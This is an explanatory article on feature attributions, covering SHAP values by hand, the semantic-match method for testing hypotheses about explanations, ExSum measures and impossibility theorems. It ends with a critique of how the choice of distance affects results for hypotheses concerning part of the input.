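# Comparing feature attributions: hypotheses about part of the input and the choice of a distance

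## Feature attributions and the conclusions people draw from them

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature of an input, that measure how much the feature contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The features are the entries of the input, such as a hospital patient's age and blood pressure or the pixels of a photograph. A number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. For an image, people usually show the numbers as a heatmap laid over the picture. According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), the most common explanation tools in medical AI are SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, and all three produce attributions.

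An attribution is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction. People usually want to draw broader conclusions, such as that one model bases its diagnoses on the liver or that another relies on the zebra crossing. Drawing such a conclusion from a heatmap requires interpretation, and checking that interpretation requires comparing many attributions with one another, for which there is no settled method.

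Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Match*, write an attribution as

$$e = M(f, x, y),$$

where $M$ is the attribution method, $f$ the model, $x$ the input and $y$ the label. Changing any of the four can change $e$. In particular, one photograph has a different attribution for each label one asks about.

### SHAP values by hand

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised this value in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. In the machine-learning version described in the textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, the players are the feature values of one instance, and the payoff is the model's prediction for that instance minus its average prediction.

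A hypothetical model predicts a patient's percentage risk of stroke from two yes-or-no features, high blood pressure and smoking. Its output is 10 for a patient with neither, 20 for high blood pressure alone, 14 for smoking alone and 40 for both. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the average output is 21. This average is the baseline, the best guess for a patient about whom nothing is known.

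For a patient with both features, the model's output is 40, which is 19 points above the expected output of 21. SHAP distributes these 19 points between the features by revealing them one at a time. Revealing high blood pressure first moves the expected output from 21 to 30 (the average of 20 and 40), and revealing smoking then moves it from 30 to 40. In the other order, smoking moves it from 21 to 27 and blood pressure from 27 to 40. A feature's SHAP value is the average change it produces over all the orders.

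| Order | Blood pressure | Smoking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Smoking first | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 11 | 8 | 19 |

The sum is the same in every row because each order starts at the baseline and ends at the output. So SHAP values always add up to the output minus the baseline, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The total can be negative. In a bike-rental example from the lecture slides of Interpretable Machine Learning, a model predicts 2,573 and its mean prediction is 4,515, so the values for humidity, temperature and wind speed sum to −1,942.

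For a set $F$ of any number of features, let $v(S)$ be the expected output when one knows only the features in $S$. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the credit given to $i$ when it is added after exactly the features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which that happens. With two features, there are two orders, each with weight ½. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive attribution that satisfies local accuracy, gives an absent feature zero, and never lowers a feature's value when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

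That uniqueness holds only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. If the same patient is compared with a patient who has neither condition, the baseline drops from 21 to 10, and blood pressure now gets 18 and smoking 12. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a starker example, the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. Against (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, since only the second differs from the baseline. Neither answer is a mistake. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that when removing a pixel from an image means replacing it with a fixed baseline value, a pixel that already has that value cannot get any credit. For example, a dog's black nose gets no credit when the baseline is black.

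The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. SHAP values for the pixels of a photograph are therefore estimates, typically made by sampling. Two runs on the same photograph can give somewhat different heatmaps, so even a definition of "the same explanation" has to allow for small differences.

### Blood pressures and pixels

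In a table of patient data, every column has a fixed meaning before a model is trained. A systolic blood pressure of 180 is informative even without the rest of the row. If an attribution marks that value as the main reason for a high risk score, a clinician knows which measurement it refers to and can question it. If the high pressure is a side effect of medication she controls, for example, she may discount the score.

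One pixel's colour value means nothing by itself. In an image, only patterns across many pixels have meaning, such as a patch with the shape and colour of a dog's head. Cinà and colleagues call individual entries of an input low-level features and patterns across groups of entries high-level features. In their terms, the low-level features of a patient table have meaning, unlike those of an image.

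They conclude that much of the criticism of attributions generalises from a problem with images, and that attributions remain usable on tables. But they acknowledge that the problem doesn't divide neatly by type of data. Tables have high-level features too. For example, a clinical phenotype may depend on glucose, body-mass index and other columns together without having a column of its own. Text falls in between, because some words are meaningful on their own and others depend on context. Time series also fall in between, because a single measurement may be clear while its course over time is much less so.

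In the stroke example, the clinician knows which columns the SHAP values belong to, but she cannot tell from one attribution whether the model has picked up the combination of high blood pressure and smoking, which is a high-level feature. Her model does have an interaction, since high blood pressure alone adds 10 points to the risk and smoking alone adds 4, but together they add 30. A second model, with outputs 2, 24, 18 and 40, has no interaction, because high blood pressure always adds 22 points and smoking always adds 16. Yet for the patient with both conditions, both models give SHAP values of 11 and 8.

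### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already expects and to ignore evidence against it. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes how it can arise. A clinician uses a model that diagnoses metabolic disorders from images, and she inspects some heatmaps that highlight build-ups of fat in the liver. She recognises fatty liver, a metabolic condition she knows well, and assumes that the model recognises it too. She then trusts the model more, which may influence her treatment decisions.

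The heatmaps support only a weaker conclusion, that pixels in that region affected the output, and don't show why they did. An article in Communications of the ACM criticizes explanation techniques in medicine generally on the same grounds, since a doctor cannot use them to determine whether an algorithm relied on a real change in the shape of an organ or on noise in the training data.

A heatmap that covers an animal's face does not establish that the model recognises the face. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the best-known illustration, two maps for one photograph of a dog. The first shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the second the evidence that it is a transverse flute, yet they look essentially the same. A viewer who saw only the first would probably conclude that the network recognises huskies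 by their faces, and viewers usually see only the first because researchers tend to demonstrate their methods on the correct label alone. Rudin expects such coincidences to be frequent because these maps tend to highlight edges, and the edges in a picture are the same for every label. She does not count how often they occur, and one photograph cannot establish that, but it is enough to show that the inference is unsafe.

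SHAP values sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline, so the maps for the two labels cannot be identical if that difference is larger for one label than for the other. But a heatmap that scales its colours to its own largest value hides the difference in sums, because it shows only the proportions between values. Whether the two attributions are the same therefore depends on whether one compares the values or their proportions.

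We know less about how often real users fall into the trap than the examples suggest. Cinà and colleagues call the empirical research scarce and cite two works, a field experiment by Wan and colleagues (2022) on risk assessment with a predictive model and a pair of studies by Bauer and colleagues (2023) in the real-estate industry. Both found confirmation bias. On a related question, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a newer user study, found that correct attributions were not enough for people to understand a model. Even when the attributions were fully correct, only 14 of 51 participants named the feature that determined the AI's decisions. Participants' ratings of the explanations also correlated only weakly with how well they could predict those decisions, so people's sense that they understand a model is poor evidence that they do.

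### Semantic match

If intuition cannot vouch for the reading of a heatmap, something else has to. The proposal in *Semantic Match* is to treat the reading as a hypothesis and test it on other inputs. Suppose that a model classifies a picture as a dog and that the explanation $e$ (the word Cinà and colleagues use for the attribution) seems to highlight the animal's tail. Write θ for that reading. There is semantic match if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

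- Does θ hold for every input whose explanation is similar to $e$?
- Does every input for which θ holds get an explanation similar to $e$?

If an input is a picture together with a label, Rudin's photograph fails the first test, because the map recurs for the label "flute", where nobody would say that the network is recognising a dog. A hypothesis about tails fails the second test if many pictures contain tails but have explanations that look nothing like $e$. In that case, whatever produced $e$ does not highlight tails in general. A picture of a panther with a visible tail can also be used in this test, because a model may use one high-level feature for several labels.

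Both questions contain the words "similar to $e$", which *Semantic Match* leaves undefined. Even with only two features, which attributions count as similar depends on the choice of distance. Suppose we compare the stroke patient's attribution, (11, 8), with (22, 16) and (8, 11). By straight-line distance, (8, 11) is closer, at about 4.2 compared with 13.6 for (22, 16). But (22, 16) keeps the same proportions and still gives blood pressure the larger value, while (8, 11) reverses the order of the two features. A clinician who wants to know which factor matters most would therefore pick (22, 16) as more similar.

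The July 2023 version of *Fixing confirmation bias* makes the distance explicit. Cinà and colleagues choose a reference input $x_c$ that satisfies the hypothesis, take its attribution $e_c$ as the reference explanation, and require that

$$\{x \in X \mid d(M(f,x,y),\, e_c) \le \epsilon\} \;=\; \{x \in X \mid (x,y) \models \theta\}.$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $d$ is a distance between explanations, $\epsilon$ is the largest distance that still counts as similar, and $\models$ means "satisfies". The left side is the set of inputs whose explanations lie within $\epsilon$ of the reference explanation, and the right side is the set of inputs that satisfy the hypothesis. Semantic match is perfect when the two sets are equal.

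With real data the two sets hardly ever match, so the paper measures their overlap with two proportions, one for each of the earlier questions. The first, known in classification as precision, is the share of inputs with explanations within $\epsilon$ of the reference that also satisfy θ. The second, recall, is the share of inputs satisfying θ whose explanations lie within $\epsilon$ of the reference. Suppose 400 of 1,000 animal pictures satisfy θ. If 100 explanations lie within $\epsilon$, 80 of them from pictures that satisfy θ, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.2. If a larger $\epsilon$ admits 500 explanations, 300 of them from pictures that satisfy θ, precision falls to 0.6 and recall rises to 0.75, although the model and its attributions are the same. Cinà and colleagues concede that the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

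The paper pays less attention here to the distance $d$, noting only that standard distances exist for vectors and matrices. This is optimistic for heatmaps. If two pictures show the same tail in opposite corners, heatmaps that both highlight the tail may have no highlighted pixels in common.

Even a perfect match would show only that the clinician's reading fits the attributions. If the attributions misrepresent the model, she has learned nothing about the model. Cinà and colleagues state that their whole approach assumes the attributions represent the model faithfully.

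The paper also uses θ inconsistently. In the tail example, the hypothesis is that the explanation highlights the tail, which is a claim about the attribution. But the set on the right of the equation contains the images that have tails, which is a condition on the input. The two can differ, since a picture may show a tail that gets no attribution. In a later version of the paper, Cinà and colleagues dropped the set equation and wrote hypotheses in the form "if A holds of the input, then B holds of its attribution", which keeps the two conditions separate.

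## What a hypothesis about explanations is

Cinà and colleagues illustrate hypotheses of the form "if A, then B" with a model that classifies road images as safe or dangerous. Their informal hypothesis is that when an image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, the model attributes considerable importance to the crossing. To make this testable, they suppose that every image comes with bounding boxes, which are rectangles that mark where the objects are. A is then the condition that the image has a box for a pedestrian and a box for a crossing. B is the condition that at least 80% of the attribution lies inside the crossing's box.

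The applicability condition A selects the cases the hypothesis is about, and the behaviour condition B specifies what their attributions should look like. A case consists of a model, an input and a label, so A can also concern the model's performance, for example by requiring a correct prediction.

Under Cinà and colleagues' definition, a case satisfies the hypothesis only if A and B both hold, so a picture of an empty motorway, where A is false, does not satisfy it. In ordinary logic it would, because an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. The stricter definition keeps irrelevant pictures from making a hypothesis look well supported.

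### Coverage, validity and sharpness

Cinà and colleagues adapted this form from *ExSum* by Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), who wanted to check the general claims that people derive from a few attributions of text. In their example, a sentiment classifier correctly labels a sentence as positive, and the word "memorable" gets a SHAP value of 0.48. A reader might conclude from this one example that the model gives large positive values to strongly positive words in general. Zhou and colleagues turn this conclusion into a rule. A holds of a word if it is more positive than "memorable" according to the dataset's sentiment scores, and B holds if its SHAP value lies between 0.479 and 1.

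They evaluate such a rule with three measures:

- Coverage is the share of all words for which A holds. Here it is 1.6%.
- Validity is the share of those words for which B also holds.
- Sharpness is one minus the probability that the attribution of a random word, whether or not A holds of it, falls in the range that B allows.

The rule about "memorable" turns out to have a validity of only 3.1%. Widening the allowed range raises validity, but at the expense of sharpness:

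| Allowed range of SHAP values | Validity | Random words in the range | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 3.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 71.4% | 28.6% |

The claim about positive words has a validity of 90.4%, but 71.4% of random words also have values in the same range, so the high validity is weak evidence of anything particular to positive words.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to summarise the classifier as a whole. They wrote nine rules that together covered every word and tuned them to a validity of about 90%, where random attribution values would have achieved about 75%. They describe the result as a crude understanding of the attributions. The rules they derived by informally inspecting ten explanations did worse, and only one of them, for stop words such as "the" and "of", was valid more than 80% of the time.

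B need not be a fixed range. For a second model, which decides whether two questions are paraphrases, Zhou and colleagues expected a word that occurs in both questions to have a similar attribution in each. To reach a validity of about 90%, they needed a margin of 0.07 when the model predicted "not a paraphrase" and 0.18 when it predicted "paraphrase".

These rules concern single words. Cinà and colleagues apply the same form to whole inputs, so that B can concern a high-level feature such as a crossing. They keep validity and write it as

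$$\mathrm{val}(\theta) = P\bigl(M(u) \models B \mid u \models A\bigr),$$

where $u$ is a case and $M(u)$ its attribution. They mention sharpness only in a footnote, and the formula there is not the one in *ExSum*: it gives the share of cases satisfying B that also satisfy A.

### Median distance and semantic-match AUC

Validity depends only on which side of a threshold each attribution falls. With a threshold of 80%, a picture with 79% of its attribution on the crossing counts against the hypothesis as much as a picture with none. Two sets of attributions can therefore have the same validity even if they are spread very differently.

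Suppose two models, one steady and one erratic, each process five pictures that satisfy A. The table lists the share of each attribution that falls on the crossing and the attribution's distance from a reference explanation with a share of 0.85. The distance here is just the difference between the two shares.

| Picture | Steady model: share | Distance | Erratic model: share | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
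| 1 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Both models have a validity of 60%, since three of the five pictures reach the threshold of 0.8 for each. In the other two pictures, the steady model still concentrates its attribution on the crossing and narrowly misses the threshold, while the erratic model places almost none there.

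Cinà and colleagues introduced two measures to capture such differences. The first is the median distance,

$$\mathrm{MD}(\theta, e_c) = \mathrm{median}\{d(M(u_i), e_c)\},$$

where $e_c$ is the reference explanation. It measures coherence, meaning how closely the attributions cluster around the reference. For the steady model, the distances in order are 0.01, 0.02, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08, so the median is 0.06. For the erratic model it is 0.14. The printed definition takes the median over all cases, but when Cinà and colleagues plot the distances in their first experiment they include only the cases that satisfy A, as this example does.

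The second measure is the semantic-match AUC, which stands for "area under the ROC curve". It measures how well closeness to the reference explanation separates the cases that satisfy the hypothesis from those that satisfy A but not B. If $i$ is a random case of the first kind and $j$ a random case of the second, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\bigl(d(e_i, e_c) < d(e_j, e_c)\bigr),$$

with ties counting as half. Three pictures satisfy the hypothesis and two do not, which makes six pairs. For the erratic model, the satisfying picture is closer to the reference in all six, so the AUC is 1. For the steady model, pictures 2 and 3 are closer than both failures, but picture 1, at 0.08, is farther away than either. That leaves four pairs out of six and an AUC of 0.67.

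The model with the less coherent attributions has the higher AUC because it behaves in two clearly different ways, and the distances show which way it behaved in each picture. The other model behaves in much the same way throughout, so its successes and failures are hard to tell apart.

Neither measure replaces validity. If five pictures all had a share of 0.79 and the reference had a share of 0.80, the median distance would be 0.01 even though none of the five satisfied the hypothesis. A picture can also be far from the reference because it satisfies the hypothesis by a wide margin. Picture 1 of the steady model, with a share of 0.93, exceeds the 80% minimum by the most and is the farthest from the reference. Cinà and colleagues regard attributions close to the cutoff as more coherent with a hypothesis, but penalising a picture for exceeding the cutoff is odd when the hypothesis sets only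 a minimum.

Both measures also depend on the reference. A reference share of 0.80 also satisfies the hypothesis, but it lowers the steady model's median distance to 0.04 and its AUC to 0. Cinà and colleagues therefore suggest drawing the reference repeatedly from the cases that satisfy the hypothesis and looking at the resulting range of scores.

### From the attributions to the model

All of these measures describe attributions. The hypothesis that a model relies on zebra crossings is about the model, so it follows from such scores only if we assume that the attributions are faithful to the model.

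Zhou and colleagues distinguish the correctness of explanations from their understandability and claim to measure only understandability. As an extreme case, they mention an explanation method that assigns 0 to every feature, which is easy to understand and completely wrong. This method would get a perfect score on their measures. The rule "every word has an attribution of 0" covers all words and is always valid. Its sharpness is also 100%, because the formula removes a word's actual attribution from the allowed range before measuring the size of that range, and here the range contains only that attribution.

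Real attribution methods do depend on the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2024) examines whether that dependence is enough to support conclusions about the model's behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the inference as a statistical test of a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether lowering a patient's blood pressure would lower the predicted risk. The test receives the attribution and outputs yes or no, possibly with some randomness.

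Sensitivity is the probability that the test outputs yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability that it outputs no when the true answer is no. Bilodeau and colleagues take both in the worst case. If $H_1$ is the set of models for which the answer is yes and $H_0$ the set for which it is no, a test $h$ has

$$\mathrm{sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_1} P(h = \text{yes}), \qquad \mathrm{spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_0} P(h = \text{no}).$$

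A weighted coin that comes up yes 70% of the time, regardless of the model, has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two sum to 1 for any such coin, so a test is better than guessing only if its sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1.

The theorems concern attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the output minus a baseline, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. They prove that under these assumptions, tests based on the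 attributions can do no better than guessing.

For example, two models might predict a patient's percentage risk of stroke from blood pressure and ignore everything else. Blood pressure takes one of four equally common values.

| Systolic pressure | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step model | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Peak model | 0 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

For a patient with a blood pressure of 160, both models output 30 and have a baseline of 20. Blood pressure is the only feature that matters, so its SHAP value is 10 in each model. But lowering the pressure to 140 would reduce the risk to 10 according to the step model and increase it to 40 according to the peak model.

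Any test that uses only this attribution must treat the two models alike. If it outputs yes with probability $p$ for the step model, where yes is right, it does the same for the peak model, where yes is wrong. Its sensitivity is then at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$, so they sum to at most 1. Such pairs are possible because completeness ties the attribution to the model's average output, which one can adjust by changing the model far from the patient. Because of linearity, one can compute the attributions of a model built from simpler pieces.

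Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to three common uses of attributions: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding spurious features it relies on, and advising people how to change a decision. The zebra-crossing hypothesis is of the same kind if "relies on the crossing" means that removing the crossing would change the output.

Despite the theorem, the attribution of 10 is still correct as a measure of how far knowing the patient's pressure moves the prediction from its average. A hypothesis about explanations is also unaffected as long as it is treated as a claim about attributions. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. Where a model is differentiable, a nonzero gradient gives the direction in which the output moves for a small enough change in the input.

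The simplest alternative is to query the model. Entering 140 instead of 160 is enough to distinguish the step model from the peak model. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once a user has defined the task concretely, repeatedly evaluating the model in this way can outperform many more complex attribution methods. One could likewise edit the zebra crossing out of the picture and run the model again, but the model may respond to traces of the editing.

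The argument above concerns the attribution for one input, but testing a hypothesis about explanations involves many, which can help distinguish models. Across the four pressures, the step model's SHAP values are −10, −10, 10 and 10, and the peak model's are −20, 20, 10 and −10. The third value is the same for both models, but the full set distinguishes them. However, this example has only four possible inputs. A real model can behave differently on inputs that nobody has examined, so agreement on a thousand pictures reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

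### Replies and further limits

Work from 2025 has largely accepted the theorem and asked which assumptions would make attributions trustworthy. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, read it as a result about assumptions that are too general. They study methods that are complete and linear, give zero to a feature that never affects the output, and react only moderately to small changes in the model. For a smooth model with inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they show that

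$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + r, \qquad \lVert r \rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2} L_x\, d\, K.$$

The first term multiplies the gradient, feature by feature, by the difference between the input $x$ and a baseline input $x'$. The remainder $r$ depends on the number of features $d$, the model's maximum curvature $K$, and $L_x$, which measures how much the attribution changes when the model changes. If the model is linear, $K$ is zero and the attribution reflects the gradient exactly. A nearly linear risk score on a dozen clinical variables is therefore a favourable case. For a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels, the bound guarantees little unless the curvature is very small.

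Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, are more pessimistic. They point out that faithfulness alone is too weak a requirement, because an explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but useless. Their definition of an informative explanation assumes someone who already knows the output and a class of functions that the model belongs to. An explanation is informative if the functions still compatible with it form a less complex class than before, where complexity is the ability of a class to fit random labels.

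By this standard, SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Gradients are informative about linear functions, but not if the functions may also contain tiny, steep wiggles, because the slope at a point then depends on the wiggle rather than the overall trend. Günther and colleagues conclude that one cannot deduce anything tangible from current explanations without a guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input.

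That conclusion is stronger than their definition supports. Even for a wiggly function, the gradient gives the exact slope at the input, so it may still answer a narrow question about that input. It counts as uninformative only because it reveals so little about the rest of the function. Their proofs do show that a single attribution of a complex model is weak evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere, which is what people usually draw conclusions about. They propose that developers disclose properties such as the model's robustness, or supply explanations that hold for a whole region around the input.

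Bilodeau and colleagues prove that satisfying both completeness and linearity does not make attributions a reliable guide to the model's behaviour. A method can satisfy both requirements, as SHAP does. Some summaries of the impossibility theorems are less careful, such as Sarpong and Commey's, which describes them as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

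*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on ranking features by importance when some features carry nearly the same information. Suppose two equally accurate models predict diabetes, one relying mainly on body weight and the other on waist measurement. A single ranking of all the features, without ties, must misrepresent one of the models. This rules out some claims about which features matter for predicting diabetes in general. Researchers can still test a hypothesis about one particular model, as long as they do not expect the result to hold for another model trained on the same data.

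## Hypotheses that concern only part of the input

Suppose a clinician's hypothesis about her stroke model is "if a patient has high blood pressure, then blood pressure has a positive SHAP value". Whether this holds does not depend on the SHAP values of smoking, age and cholesterol. Cinà and colleagues call such hypotheses local. They say only that these hypotheses pertain to part of the input, but one can define the term precisely.

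Let $S$ be a set of features and $e_S$ the part of an attribution $e$ that belongs to them. The behaviour condition B is local to $S$ if, for any two attributions $e$ and $e'$,

$$e_S = e'_S \;\Rightarrow\; (e \models B \Leftrightarrow e' \models B).$$

In words, changing the attribution outside $S$ never changes whether B holds. A hypothesis is local if its B is local to some set smaller than the whole input. The clinician's hypothesis is local to blood pressure. It is also local to blood pressure and smoking together, because a B that is local to $S$ is also local to any larger set containing $S$. The informative set is therefore the smallest one to which B is local.

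The definition lets the numbers in an attribution vary freely, although real SHAP values have a fixed sum for a given output and baseline. Suppose we allowed only attributions of three features that sum to 0.5. The condition "$x_1$ has a positive value" would then be local to both $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, even though the second set doesn't contain $x_1$, because $x_1$ is positive exactly when the other two sum to less than 0.5. This cannot happen when the numbers vary freely. If B is local to both $S$ and $T$, it is then also local to their overlap, so there is always a single smallest set to which B is local.

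A local hypothesis is different from a local explanation, which explains one prediction. SHAP values are local explanations whether a hypothesis concerns one of them or all of them. Locality also does not depend on how many inputs a hypothesis applies to. "If a patient is over 90, no feature has a SHAP value above 5" applies to few patients but concerns every feature. "Blood pressure has a positive SHAP value for every patient" applies to all patients but concerns one feature. The applicability condition A determines how many inputs a hypothesis applies to, and B determines how many features it concerns.

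If B is local to $S$, a distance can leave out the values outside $S$ without losing anything B depends on, provided it compares every value in $S$. If B is not local to $S$, any distance that is zero whenever two attributions agree on $S$ will be zero for some pair in which only one attribution satisfies B.

### Sets that change with the input

In a table, $S$ can be the same columns for every patient, so we can compare two patients by subtracting one's blood-pressure attribution from the other's. For a hypothesis about zebra crossings, $S$ contains the pixels of the crossing, which differ from picture to picture. The definition then needs a set $S(u)$ for each case $u$, and B is local if changing the attribution outside $S(u)$ never changes whether B holds in that case.

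The case must determine this set of features before anyone looks at the attribution. Otherwise, the hypothesis "the five largest values are all positive" would count as local to five features, even though raising a sixth value can change which five are largest.

Both kinds occur in text. Zhou and colleagues expect most of their rules to allow a constant range of values for a word, so those rules are local to that word. Their rule about paraphrases compares a word with its match in the other question, so it is local to two words whose positions vary. They also describe a rule that a word must have a higher attribution than every verb in the sentence, and this rule is local to the word and the verbs, however many there are.

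When $S$ varies, the regions in two inputs may differ in size, and there is no given way to pair their entries. This problem doesn't arise in the experiment where Cinà and colleagues first noticed local hypotheses, because the data is a table with three fixed columns.

### The synthetic experiment

Cinà and colleagues generated two normally distributed features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a feature $x_3$ that is either 0 or 1. They computed the outcome from

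$$x_1x_3 - (1-x_3)x_1 + x_2$$

by applying a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then a threshold of 0.5. The outcome is therefore positive when the formula is above zero. For $x_3 = 1$ the formula reduces to $x_1 + x_2$, and for $x_3 = 0$ it reduces to $-x_1 + x_2$. So $x_3$ decides whether a high $x_1$ raises or lowers the chance of a positive outcome. This interaction is the high-level feature that they hoped to find in the attributions.

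They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the outcome. It separated the two outcomes perfectly, with a classification AUC of 1.00. They then computed SHAP values and tested this hypothesis:

- A: $x_1$ is negative and $x_3$ is 0.
- B: the SHAP value of $x_1$ is positive.

Cinà and colleagues first used the Euclidean distance over all three SHAP values, $\sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2 + \Delta_3^2}$, where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between two attributions in feature $i$. The median distance from the reference explanation was 0.20, and a histogram showed a group of points much farther away. They thought $x_2$ caused this, because it contributes to the distance but is irrelevant to the hypothesis, so they removed it and measured again.

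| Features in the distance | Median distance | Semantic-match AUC |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 0.09 | 0.92 |

They concluded that the attributions match the hypothesis reasonably well and that the distance should depend on the hypothesis.

It is unclear what the two AUC values measure. The July 2023 version of the paper has the same four numbers, but in that version Cinà and colleagues compare the points that satisfy A with all other points. The later definition leaves out the points that do not satisfy A, which would normally give a different result.

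### Why the median had to fall

The argument for the smaller distance can be written in four steps:

1. The hypothesis makes no claim about the attribution of $x_2$.
2. A distance for testing a hypothesis should count only differences that matter to it, so it should leave out $x_2$.
3. Without $x_2$, the median distance falls from 0.20 to 0.09 and the AUC remains high.
4. Therefore the attributions match the hypothesis.

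The claim about $x_2$ is correct, since B is local to $x_1$. The principle that only relevant differences should count is also plausible, and is a reason to drop $x_2$ before computing anything. But dropping it changes the question from whether whole explanations are alike, as in the original semantic match, to whether they are alike in $x_1$ and $x_3$.

The weak point is the inference from the smaller median. Removing a coordinate can never increase a Euclidean distance, because

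$$\sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_3^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2 + \Delta_3^2}.$$

Every distance shrinks or stays the same, so the median does too. Removing $x_1$, the only feature that B depends on, could not have raised the median either, and removing all three features would have lowered it to zero.

The size of the drop is slightly more informative. If each feature contributed a third of every squared distance, removing one would multiply the distances by $\sqrt{2/3}$ and lower the median from 0.20 to about 0.16. The actual drop was larger, which suggests that the attributions of $x_2$ were farther from the reference than those of the other features. But the larger drop doesn't show that the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_3$ are unusually similar among the points that satisfy the hypothesis.

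To show that, one needs a control group. The table below gives four made-up points, with a reference explanation of (0.5, 0, 0.5).

| Point | Satisfies the hypothesis | SHAP values | Distance, all features | Distance, $x_1$ and $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | (0.4, 1.5, 0.4) | 1.51 | 0.14 |
| Q | yes | (0.7, −1.0, 0.7) | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| R | no | (−0.5, 0.2, −0.5) | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| T | no | (−0.3, −0.4, −0.3) | 1.20 | 1.13 |

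All four distances shrink, but the median falls by 83% for P and Q, from 1.27 to 0.21, and by only 3% for R and T, from 1.31 to 1.27. This difference, rather than the 83% drop alone, is evidence that the points satisfying the hypothesis cluster around the reference in $x_1$ and $x_3$. Cinà and colleagues report no median for a comparison group, and their histogram contains only points that satisfy A. A second control would be to remove $x_1$ or $x_3$ instead of $x_2$ and see whether the median falls by as much.

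The AUC is a partial control because it depends only on the order of the distances, so shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change it. Removing $x_2$ raises the AUC from 0.5 to 1 in the made-up example. In the experiment, removing it lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.92, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 1% to 8%. If $x_2$ had added only noise, removing it should have improved the separation or left it about the same. Both AUCs in the experiment come from a single reference explanation, so another reference might have given a different result.

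In an appendix to the July 2023 version, Cinà and colleagues give further results from a repetition with 1,000 points. They report precision and recall for the points that satisfy A, at two values of the threshold $\epsilon$.

| $\epsilon$ | Features in the distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | $x_1, x_3$ | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0.66 | 0.42 |
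| 0.2 | $x_1, x_3$ | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Dropping $x_2$ could not have lowered recall, because a point within $\epsilon$ of the reference stays within $\epsilon$ when a coordinate is removed. Precision could have risen or fallen, and it fell at both thresholds. Raising $\epsilon$ while keeping all three features has the same effect, so these figures are not evidence that $x_2$ was the problem. When Cinà and colleagues added noise to the outcome, dropping $x_2$ again lowered precision and raised recall.

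Researchers in outlying aspect mining, who look for the features in which a given data point is most unusual, face the same problem. Samariya, Aryal and Ting (2020) explain in *A new effective and efficient measure for outlying aspect mining* that distances grow with the number of features, so one cannot directly compare distances based on different numbers of features. *A Comprehensive Survey on Outlying Aspect Mining Methods* (2020) describes freedom from this bias as essential to any score in the field.

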